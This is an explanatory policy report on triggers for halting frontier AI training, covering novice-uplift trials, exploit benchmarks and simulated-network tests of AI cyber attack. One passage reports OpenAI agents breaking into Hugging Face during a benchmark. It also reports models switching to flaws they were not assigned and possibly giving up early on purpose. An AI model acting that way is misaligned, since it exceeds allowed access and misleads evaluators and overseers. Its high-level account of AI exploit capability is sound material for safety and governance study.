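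The researchers compare their totals with $1 billion, a threshold taken from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. On the central estimate, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added harm below $1 billion. But SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, whereas the estimates are annual totals made up mostly of small crimes. A million separate thefts of $1,000 would not meet the law's definition, although they add up to $1 billion. SB 53 also covers cyber attacks only when the AI model acts without meaningful human oversight, so its definition is closest to the autonomous level.

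### Updating the estimate as evidence arrives

Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, propose modelling cyber risk as a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. They do not propose a threshold. Murray and colleagues use a simple network of this kind for each scenario. The Berkeley paper's case study is phishing. AI can make fake messages more convincing, tailor them to the victim, automate the websites and accounts behind them, and increase their number, while defenders can use AI to block the messages. Each of these effects becomes a variable that analysts can estimate from tests, incident reports or expert judgement.

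The advantage is that new evidence updates every estimate that depends on it. In another invented example, officials think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model can write working exploits for hardened systems. The model passes a test that 90% of models with this ability pass, but that 30% of models without it also pass. Bayes' rule raises the probability from 20% to 43%, and the estimated chances of break-ins and severe losses rise accordingly. If the officials then declared the line crossed, there would still be a 57% chance that they were wrong.

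A treaty would therefore have to specify both the harm and the probability at which the halt begins. Publishing a risk model's inputs would at least let rival governments see which ones they disagreed about, which is one reason Murray and colleagues give for publishing their numbers. But a government that wanted to keep training could dispute any of dozens of inputs, most of which are matters of judgement. Risk models therefore seem more useful for choosing a trigger beforehand than for deciding whether an AI model has crossed it.

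### What averages hide

In June 2017, attackers hijacked the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used, to distribute NotPetya, malware that spread by itself through the networks it reached. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya destroyed data far beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk and FedEx each reported losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the White House estimated the total at more than $10 billion. The attack is usually described as the costliest cyber attack on record.

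NotPetya, the worst attack in history, did $10 billion in damage. Spread over a decade, that is $1 billion a year, or 0.2% of the assumed annual cost of cybercrime, so it barely shows in an annual average. A government would still worry more about NotPetya than about losing the same sum to thousands of unrelated frauds, because the damage came all at once and in many countries. The losses were correlated because the same malware hit all the victims, and many had the same weaknesses.

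The formula ignores whether attacks succeed or fail together, which matters for the autonomous attacks in the worked example. If the 10,000 attempts are independent, about 500 succeed each year, total losses are almost always between $0.9 billion and $1.1 billion, and no victim loses more than $2 million. If all 10,000 instead rely on one flaw in widely used software, there might be a 5% chance each year that the attack works everywhere before anyone can stop it. Most years would then have no losses, but about once in twenty years they would reach $20 billion, twice the cost of NotPetya. The expected harm is $1 billion a year in both cases. Real losses in the second case would probably be higher, because recovery specialists cannot help thousands of companies at once.

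NotPetya caused the highest loss of any cyberattack so far, but future losses could be higher. It only just reached the lower of Karnofsky's two bars and fell well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Decades of worms, state attacks and organised crime have never produced a cyber disaster on OpenAI's scale, which is a fair reason for scepticism. But few groups have had both the skill and the will to cause one, and AI could increase the number with the skill.

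NotPetya spread using stolen passwords and an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. The attackers did not have to direct it after release. AI with expert-level vulnerability discovery could supply exploits of that quality without a leak and before a fix existed. A worm built on one of them would not need an AI model that could plan a long intrusion. This is the best historical argument for halting at expert-level discovery rather than waiting for autonomous attacks.

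### Many small crimes or a few disasters

Those who think the volume of crime matters most can point out that criminals already steal from ordinary people and small firms every day, whereas the disasters these models associate with elite hacking have seldom or never occurred. Better defences may not remove the problem. Anterola and colleagues calculate that total added harm would still be $30.7 billion if defenders used AI to prevent three-quarters of the added harm in the bottom two tiers.

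But this is a better argument for safeguards, policing and stronger defences than for a halt, since on these estimates the models that criminals already have account for most of the harm. Anterola and colleagues note that their estimates tie the number of attacks to the number of people making them, and that a fully autonomous system could launch many more. The number of attacks may therefore be a reason to halt at the autonomous level, even though it is a poor one at the novice level.

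Those who worry more about rare disasters can argue that only harm that safeguards cannot contain would justify a halt, but this position is hard to support with evidence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with attacks that don't yet happen. If no amateurs currently attack the control systems of uranium plants, the baseline is zero attackers and zero attempts, and multiplying by any uplift still gives zero. Entirely new kinds of attack are even harder to model, and the study does not model extreme losses separately.

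A halt is meant to prevent disasters, however, and average harm can be low even if one year in twenty is ruinous. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount. For a halt, the useful number would be the probability of a single attack costing more than $10 billion within a year, estimated for each of the three levels. Neither they nor Anterola and colleagues calculate it, and they would have very little historical data to estimate it from, since NotPetya is the only precedent.

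## Controlled trials of AI help for unskilled attackers

Murray and colleagues had to ask experts how much AI helps attackers. For unskilled attackers, researchers can measure part of that help directly by giving an AI model to some volunteers but not others and setting everyone the same hacking tasks. In one such trial for the British government, the research organisation RAND found that the chatbots of 2025 gave beginners little measurable help with complete attacks. RAND then gave the same tasks to AI agents, programs that let a model run commands and act on the results by itself. The agents solved all of them with almost no human help, which makes it hard to treat helping novices and autonomous attack as separate levels.

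### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that can use the AI model or a control group that can't. This spreads skilled and motivated people fairly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Real criminals do not volunteer, so researchers recruit students or professionals, whose motives differ. A trial can also test only a few ways of attacking, and finding no uplift on those is weak evidence about the rest. People in the control group may cheat by using a chatbot, which is much easier to get than an experimental drug in a medical trial.

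The AI model may also change during a study. One researcher planning a cybersecurity trial noticed that a public model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Users also change with practice. An interviewee at an AI company expected that someone who had never used a chatbot would gain little at first but might succeed after six months. States would have to live for years with the model that triggered a halt, so they need to know what people will eventually do with it, which a trial lasting a few hours can't measure.

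### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half had no AI.

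The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text. They covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Three of them were complete attack chains, which include every step of an attack from beginning to end, like the intrusion at the water company.

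Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant in any skill tier.

This result does not rule out an effect from AI, because splitting 157 people by both AI access and skill leaves small groups. If 10 of 40 novices finished a chain without AI and 17 of 40 finished it with AI, the gain would be 17.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about -3 to 38 points. In this invented example, researchers would need about 110 novices per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain that size. RAND's 18 points could therefore be due to chance, or the true effect could be considerably larger.

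AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. The chatbot gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, but did not make them better at every later step. In the formula for expected harm, this would mainly increase the number of attempts and add few successes against difficult targets.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times faster for technical participants. These differences were not significant either, and they are harder to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker people finish, those who finished with AI and those who finished without it were not equally skilled.

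Half of the participants with AI received refusals, and 40% of those, or about one in five overall, had to follow up three or more times. Criminals using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would not face these refusals, so the trial may understate how much a model with the same abilities could help them.

### Other evidence on beginners

A smaller study found clearer uplift by counting steps as well as finished attacks. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks. Those with code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The AI group did better on seven of the eight tasks, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers combined the results task by task. They estimated a 59% chance (interval 46%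 to 72%) that a person with AI would do better than a person without it, where 50% would mean no effect.

Both studies are consistent with chatbots helping beginners get started but rarely helping them finish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial with 153 novices, had a similar result. About 5.2% of the people with AI completed a laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

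It is less clear whether beginners gain more than experts. RAND's estimates suggest they do, and Che and colleagues found that weaker performers closed about half of their gap to the best. A three-day contest suggested the opposite. Hack The Box, which sells security training, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI raised the output of elite teams as much as 4.1 times. Early-career teams with AI were 12.5% slower on average, according to MSP Channel's *AI vs. human*.

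The contest was not randomised, and the teams that chose to use AI may have differed in other ways from those that did not. The RAND and contest results might also be compatible. Technical people could probably complete RAND's easiest chain without help, which left little room for improvement, whereas people who knew how to direct an agent had an advantage on the contest's hardest challenges. The other evidence on beginners is even more limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) reports on a single student, one of its two authors, who found that an agent made it easier to start hacking.

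### From advice to action

In the follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models write and run programs on a computer. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Participants in the original trial, who had eight hours and a chatbot, almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and intervened only minimally, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

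Since the trial, RAND had switched to newer models and had them do the work themselves. A chatbot can explain how to gain administrator rights, but a beginner still has to type the commands, recognise an error and describe it well enough to get useful advice. An agent reads the error and tries something else. Because RAND made both changes at once, its comparison can't show how much each contributed.

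Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating them in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They gave an assistant running three Claude models to 41 people in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges, and ran the same models as autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, for less than $100, which would have put it second among the human teams.

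People often held the AI back. Many pasted in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this", and beginners gave the assistant too little information. Among participants with no real experience of AI or hacking, 85% solved one challenge or none. The agents did not need a person to write good prompts. The model also mattered, as the leading agent's score fell to 1,100 points when it used the much weaker Haiku 3.5. The contest suggests that both changes contributed to the difference between RAND's two studies. However, it was not a randomised comparison, and the agents could attempt each challenge up to three times.

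The evidence in RAND's follow-up does not fully support its title. No novices took part, and the researchers inferred what novices could do from how little guidance the agent needed. Someone without technical experience may struggle to install Claude Code, though Sperisen and colleagues expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on another model's progress on the target, so some of the results may look better than they should.

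The more important gap is that nobody was defending the systems. An attacker in a capture-the-flag challenge doesn't need to avoid detection, whereas a company that monitors its network might detect the attacker and cut it off. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably now exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. The study provides no comparable evidence that they would succeed against a hardened target.

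### Why novice uplift and autonomy merge

With a chatbot, the person and the AI both contribute to the result. If an agent does everything after the first instruction, a novice's chance of success is roughly the agent's own, so:

**novice uplift ≈ agent's success rate without skilled guidance − novice's success rate without AI**

For attacks that novices can hardly ever carry out alone, the last term is close to zero, so novice uplift nearly equals the agent's success rate. Evaluators could then measure uplift by running the agent with simple instructions, without recruiting anyone. This would remove much of the delay that makes trials a poor source of early warning. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, but its report came out in late May, when the models it had tested were already out of date.

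The remaining difference between the two levels is the difficulty of the target. Halting at novice uplift would amount to halting once AI can attack poorly defended systems by itself, while the autonomous threshold concerns hardened ones. UK AISI has reported that a version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated networks, which are a harder test than RAND's challenges. In real misuse, Anthropic found that people no longer have to be among the most technically sophisticated to work across every stage of an attack.

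A novice with an AI agent would still have to choose a victim and, if the aim were money, collect and launder it without being caught. None of these studies tested those steps, so the formula describes uplift in breaking into systems and probably overstates uplift in crime.

One objection is that complete autonomy is the wrong thing to look for. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, argues that AI can change the economics of attacks by making the hardest steps take little effort, even if a person directs the operation. Many small firms are safe mainly because the few people able to break into them have more valuable targets. If those people could attack far more victims for the same effort, the firms would lose that protection. Irregular supports this with results from its own tests, not with measurements of real campaigns. If it is right, neither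 a novice trial nor a test of unaided agents would catch the change, because the people who benefit would already have some skill.

### Choosing the baseline

Whether a model has crossed a novice threshold depends on what the novices would otherwise have used. A chatbot that repeats a public tutorial will appear to give substantial uplift over a control group with no tools, but much of that uplift disappears if the control group can search the internet and download ready-made attack programs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that cyber studies usually compare a model with internet search, but that a developer deciding whether to release a new model might instead compare it with other available models.

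RAND's two studies show how much this matters. The table shows when states would have halted training if they had agreed to do so once AI greatly increased the share of novices who could complete RAND's harder challenges. This assumes novices could get the same results from Claude Code as RAND's researchers did.

| What novices would otherwise use | Chatbots of 2025 | Claude Code with the 4.6 models | A more capable model released later |
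|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| Chatbots of 2025 | Not crossed, as this is the baseline | Crossed | Crossed |
| Claude Code with the 4.6 models | Not applicable | Not crossed, as this is the baseline | Not crossed, since the baseline already solves every challenge |

With the baseline in the bottom row, a model far more dangerous than any before it would show no uplift. Some companies nonetheless use moving baselines like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a cyber threshold that requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a moderately skilled person. The threshold does not define how much uplift is material, and each public release raises the baseline for the next model.

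When a threshold is measured against the best public model, total risk can grow without any model crossing it. Suppose a treaty halts training when a model raises novices' success by 20 points over that baseline. If each new public model adds 15 points, five models could take success from 5% to 80% without triggering a halt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic and finds that developers already use inconsistent baselines. Rivalry makes the problem worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the possibility that companies will include the AI they expect from competitors in their baselines, so that each behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

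States could keep the baseline from drifting by fixing it, for example at what novices could do with the internet but no AI. OpenAI's framework includes a similar test of whether a harm was possible with the tools of 2021. Against such a baseline, however, publicly available agents have probably already crossed a threshold for helping novices attack undefended systems.

Sperisen and colleagues recommend harder tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although this would make the tests much more complex and expensive. But a novice with an agent could pass such a test only if the agent could get past good defences by itself, so a treaty that used the test would in effect set its threshold at autonomous attack.

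## Tests of finding flaws and of turning them into working attacks

RAND's agents attacked deliberately vulnerable systems that nobody was defending. Expert-level discovery is a harder standard that involves two skills, finding flaws and writing exploits for them, which AI models acquired at different times. By the second half of 2025, the best agents could find real flaws about as dependably as experts, but they could rarely exploit flaws in well-defended software until the spring of 2026. A halt threshold for exploit writing would be easier to measure and closer to the harm than one for discovery, but the best models have probably crossed it already.

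### From a flaw to a working attack

Researchers often notice a flaw when an unusual input makes a program crash, but an attacker usually gains little from a program that has stopped. To take control, the attacker has to make the program fail in a precise way that causes it to run the attacker's instructions. Operating systems and browsers make this difficult, for example by placing code at unpredictable locations in memory and limiting what each part of a program can reach. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that an exploit has to work against the whole system, including these defences, and that writing exploits remained slow manual work long after tools could produce crashes automatically.

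A useful exploit also has to be reliable. If it works once in twenty attempts, the other nineteen may crash the target and alert its defenders. Reliability matters even more when an attack chains several exploits together, since three that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. Someone who finds one flaw in a browser therefore still has much work to do before controlling a visitor's computer.

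### Tests that start from known flaws

*CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the program's source code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The best systems succeeded about 20% of the time when the test came out in June 2025. Success roughly means producing a crash, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model could attack anyone. The project did, however, lead to the discovery of 34 zero-days. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 vulnerabilities to test the whole path from finding a flaw to repairing it, but it does not test full exploits either.

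*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far models can get from crashing a program to building a working exploit. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, with V8's usual defences left on. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for such a flaw, even if Google has already published a fix. Each model received the fix, so the test does not measure discovery. Models had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 rounds of thinking and acting per attempt. An automatic checker used random values to confirm that the model had achieved each step.

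The table shows how many of the 41 flaws four of the nine models could take to each step in at least one attempt.

| Step | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.1 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 38 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 13 |
| Control memory inside V8's own compartment | 35 | 13 | 16 | 3 |
| Reach memory outside the compartment | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
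| Redirect the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the attacker's code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most models could trigger many of the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could regularly turn them into working exploits. GPT-5.5 completed one exploit when it ran inside OpenAI's coding tool. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited, counting failures. An attacker would need at least one more exploit to escape the browser's sandbox.

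*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software. Of its 898 vulnerabilities, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw, and must retrieve a secret to prove that it has run unauthorised code. With a two-hour limit and standard defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. No other model tested exploited more than 15.

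Ordinary defences stopped most of the exploits. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences turned on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. But when the researchers extended the time limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept succeeding at more tasks, so the two-hour test understates what a patient attacker could get from it.

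Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. GPT-5.5 used a different flaw 90 times. In some cases the model abandoned the original flaw as useless and searched for others. OpenAI's agents were taking the ExploitGym test when they broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who measures this ability for a treaty would need to contain the models much better than OpenAI did.

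### Flaws found in software people use

A model might do well on prepared tasks and badly on software whose flaws nobody has mapped. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that one system found 77% of them. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) gives 86% for the August 2025 final, along with 18 real zero-days found in 54 million lines of code, at about $152 per task. The two percentages may count different sets of systems or flaws. Because the organisers know how many flaws they planted, they can calculate how many a system missed, which they can't do for real flaws.

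Google's agent Big Sleep was finding unknown flaws in real software as early as 2024. Even so, in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judged that AI models could not beat human experts and that traditional methods still dominated the search for vulnerabilities. That judgement soon became outdated. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of published evidence that has not yet been peer reviewed, found that 97% of the zero-days reported by an agent for Android apps in August 2025 held up. By October 2026 developers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws that Big Sleep had reported.

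The largest claims concern Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws, and that engineers at the company with no formal security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had a success rate near zero at writing exploits by itself. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, some in the security community were sceptical, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. Anthropic could not publish the details of flaws that developers had not yet fixed. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* explains that it instead published hashes, which work like fingerprints of documents. Once Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can check that it wrote them before the announcement.

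Outsiders have since confirmed much of the claim. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6% of them. Lee and Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University, ran the ExploitBench test themselves, although they had access to the model through an agreement with Anthropic. The total is less certain. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic claims that its programme for repairing software with the model has found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but it has yet to disclose many of them individually. Wired-GOV's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that the 271 Firefox flaws credited to the model came without severity ratings.

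### What OpenAI found with Astra

OpenAI's case for placing Astra at its Critical level includes a perfect score on ExploitBench. Less than four months earlier, Mythos Preview had fully exploited 18 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra ran its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain.

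OpenAI then had experts direct Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full administrator control. The group attacking the water company needed these steps to take over the first laptop. OpenAI describes the two chains separately and does not report that Astra went on to move through a network.

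OpenAI ran all of these tests itself and has not named an outside organisation that reproduced the chains. It was reporting the two zero-days from the V8 test to the maintainers, who could confirm that the flaws are real but not how much help the model had in exploiting them. The published summary of the Critical level describes Astra as working without "a person guiding each step", which leaves open how much guidance the experts gave in total. The abilities OpenAI reports for Astra are greater than those reported for Mythos Preview, but the evidence for them has been checked less. A rival government would have good reason to take the Astra results seriously, but it could not confirm them.

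### Whether finding or exploiting flaws matters more

Some people think discovery is the decisive ability because a flaw must be found before anyone can exploit or fix it. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used mathematical models of the contest between attackers and defenders and concluded that better discovery could help attackers more.

Chauvin (2026), in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, explains why the effect may reverse. An attacker's stock of zero-days consists of the flaws it has found minus those the defender has also found. If a program has N serious flaws, and the two sides search independently and find shares a and d of them, then:

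**attacker's stock = N × a × (1 − d)**

Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find 5% of them, the attacker has about 48 that the defender has missed. If AI raises both shares to 50%, the attacker has 250, but at 95% the number falls back to about 48. Better discovery therefore helps attackers up to a point, after which further improvement reduces their advantage. Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed, which would put those programs past the worst point. Defenders do better still if both sides use the same model, because they will probably find many of the same flaws. The calculation assumes that developers fix the flaws they find and that users install the fixes, which often takes months or never happens.

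Others argue that exploit writing is the decisive skill, because it has been scarce and is the one that causes harm. Chauvin notes that in 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of those that attackers had actually used, while around 4,000 received a critical rating. He thinks attackers left most of the critical ones alone mainly because they lacked the time to write exploits. The comparison is rough, since some critical flaws are hard to exploit or sit in software nobody wants to attack. NotPetya also fits the argument, because it used a leaked exploit for a flaw that already had a fix.

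Recent records are consistent with the exploitation view. Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 newly published vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Yet the median time between publication and CISA's listing of an attack has stayed between two and five days every year since 2022. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that attackers were no more or less likely to use flaws that AI had discovered in the first half of 2026. The records show no matching rise in attacks so far, but criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools, or CISA's catalogue may miss many attacks. Lbath and colleagues say they cannot tell from the records which explanation is right.

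Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which Chauvin co-wrote in June 2026, warns against conflating finding flaws with exploiting them, and the two skills have advanced at different rates. Chauvin argues that many serious flaws are easy to see once someone reads the right piece of code, and that Mythos Preview found so many partly because nobody had searched most of those programs. Writing exploits can be much harder. Models essentially failed to write them for real targets at the start of 2026, but Mythos Preview was later very good at it. Agents could find flaws with expert accuracy about eight months before any model was known to write reliable exploits against a hardened browser engine.

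A trigger based on discovery alone would have halted training in the summer of 2025, when models could seldom turn the flaws they found into serious attacks and defenders had much to gain from better models. A trigger based on exploitation would not have halted it until the spring of 2026. The exploitation trigger seems the better choice, because it is closer to the harm and leaves states time to use AI for repairs. Its main disadvantage is short notice. Anthropic's models had almost no success at exploitation, then improved sharply within one generation, so states that waited for this trigger might learn that a model had reached it only after the model existed.

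ExploitBench partly remedies this by scoring progress in steps. Several public models could control memory inside V8's compartment for 10 to 16 of the flaws but never ran the attacker's code. A pass-or-fail test would have scored them zero, the same as a model that could do nothing. A treaty could treat the middle steps as a warning that triggers more frequent inspections, and require a halt only for complete exploits. The warning might still come too late if models climb the last steps as quickly as Anthropic's did.

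### Whether a test can define "expert level"

Writing an exploit is hard, but *Rising From the Ashes* notes that checking whether it works is usually easy and unambiguous. This makes exploits good evidence, because two rival governments could run the same exploit on the same software and see the same result. Discovery is harder to score, because nobody knows how many flaws in a real program a model has missed.

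It is much less clear what result would make a model an expert. None of the tests above had human experts attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. Lbath and colleagues call a system expert at discovery if its reports are correct as often as an expert's would be, and they assume a rate of about 90% where no figure has been published. This is a sensible measure of how much checking the reports need, but a model that reported ten simple flaws, nine of them real, would qualify even if it had missed hundreds of serious ones. Their separate category for systems that find flaws in code experts have examined for years is closer to what "elite" ought to mean, and they place only Mythos Preview in it.

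Other comparisons with people are no more decisive. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that XBOW, an automated attack-testing system, reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and the owners had confirmed and resolved 130 of them. Such a leaderboard rewards volume, and people and machines do not work on it with the same time or targets. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* uses private tasks that experts designed to require expert skill. Models solved almost none of the hardest tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn, but Irregular does not report what share human experts solve.

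A proper human baseline would be expensive and open to dispute. Suppose expert teams spent a month on each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench and exploited 30, while a model spent a few hours on each and exploited 18. The model would probably win if both had equal time, and the experts would if time were unlimited. The treaty would have to specify which comparison counts.

A model that saw a test's answers during training can look more capable than it is, a problem called contamination. Testing on recent flaws, as OpenAI did, addresses this, but each new set may be easier or harder than the last. Keeping the tasks secret also helps, but Anterola and colleagues point out that when a company relies on its own private tests, third parties cannot easily verify whether it has crossed a threshold. States could avoid both contamination and private tests by setting a rule for choosing the flaws instead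 of a fixed list, such as testing every serious flaw that the makers of certain browsers and operating systems disclose in the 90 days before the test.

Scores on these tests also rise quickly toward the maximum. Irregular reports that the best score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. CERT-EU describes a similar rise on CVE-Bench, a set of critical vulnerabilities in real software, from 13% to 90% in less than a year. OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench less than four months after its release. This does not matter if the score that triggers a halt is well below the maximum, but once the best model has a perfect score, states cannot use the test to determine whether its successor is more dangerous.

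Small tests make it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the 41 flaws are a random sample, Mythos Preview's 18 successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 30% to 59%, so the test could not show whether the model had crossed a 50% threshold. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the official British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 estimated its overall cyber score from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The parties would also have to agree on how many attempts a model gets, because a model that succeeds in 14% of attempts will succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 36% of the time.

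A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. In *Aftershock* (2026), an agent ran out of budget on three operating-system flaws that were known to be exploitable because people had already published exploits for them. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. They also saw models give up early or refuse for safety reasons, and a state trying to avoid a halt could encourage this behavior.

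The most awkward problem with using expert-level vulnerability discovery as a trigger is that models have probably already passed any reasonable definition of it. Lbath and colleagues conclude that even open-weight agents now find flaws with expert accuracy, after 94.5% of the reports from one system using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro proved correct. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts to write exploits on a browser-engine test, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 also wrote working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

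States that chose expert-level exploitation as their trigger would therefore have to halt training at once or set the line higher than existing tests can measure. They could measure the cost of each working exploit a model produces, which can keep falling after the pass rate has reached 100%. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate of about $2,000 each for a set of Windows exploits. A limit on cost would be closer to Karnofsky's concern about large numbers of exploit chains arriving at once, but a limit in dollars would shift whenever a company changed its prices, so states would have to count computing power instead.

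## Simulated networks as a test of autonomous attack

A model that can write an exploit may still fail inside a network, where it has to spend hours collecting passwords, moving between machines and recovering from its own mistakes. Researchers test this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. On the UK AI Security Institute's ranges, AI went from almost no progress in 2024 to a perfect record on the hardest network in late 2026. But none of those tests required the AI to both start outside the network and face a security team trying to stop it.

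### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, which simulates a small corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from mapping the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours, but an earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14. Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, like the one that ran the pumps at the water company.

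On both ranges the model starts with a foothold in the network, as if an attacker had already tricked an employee into giving them access. AISI tells the model to attack and lets it work until it finishes or uses up its budget, usually 100 million tokens (the units of text it processes and produces). AISI counts how many steps the model completes in each run and how many runs reach the end.

| Model | Release | Average steps out of 32 | Runs that completed the attack |
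|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15, only 5 of them with the full budget |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
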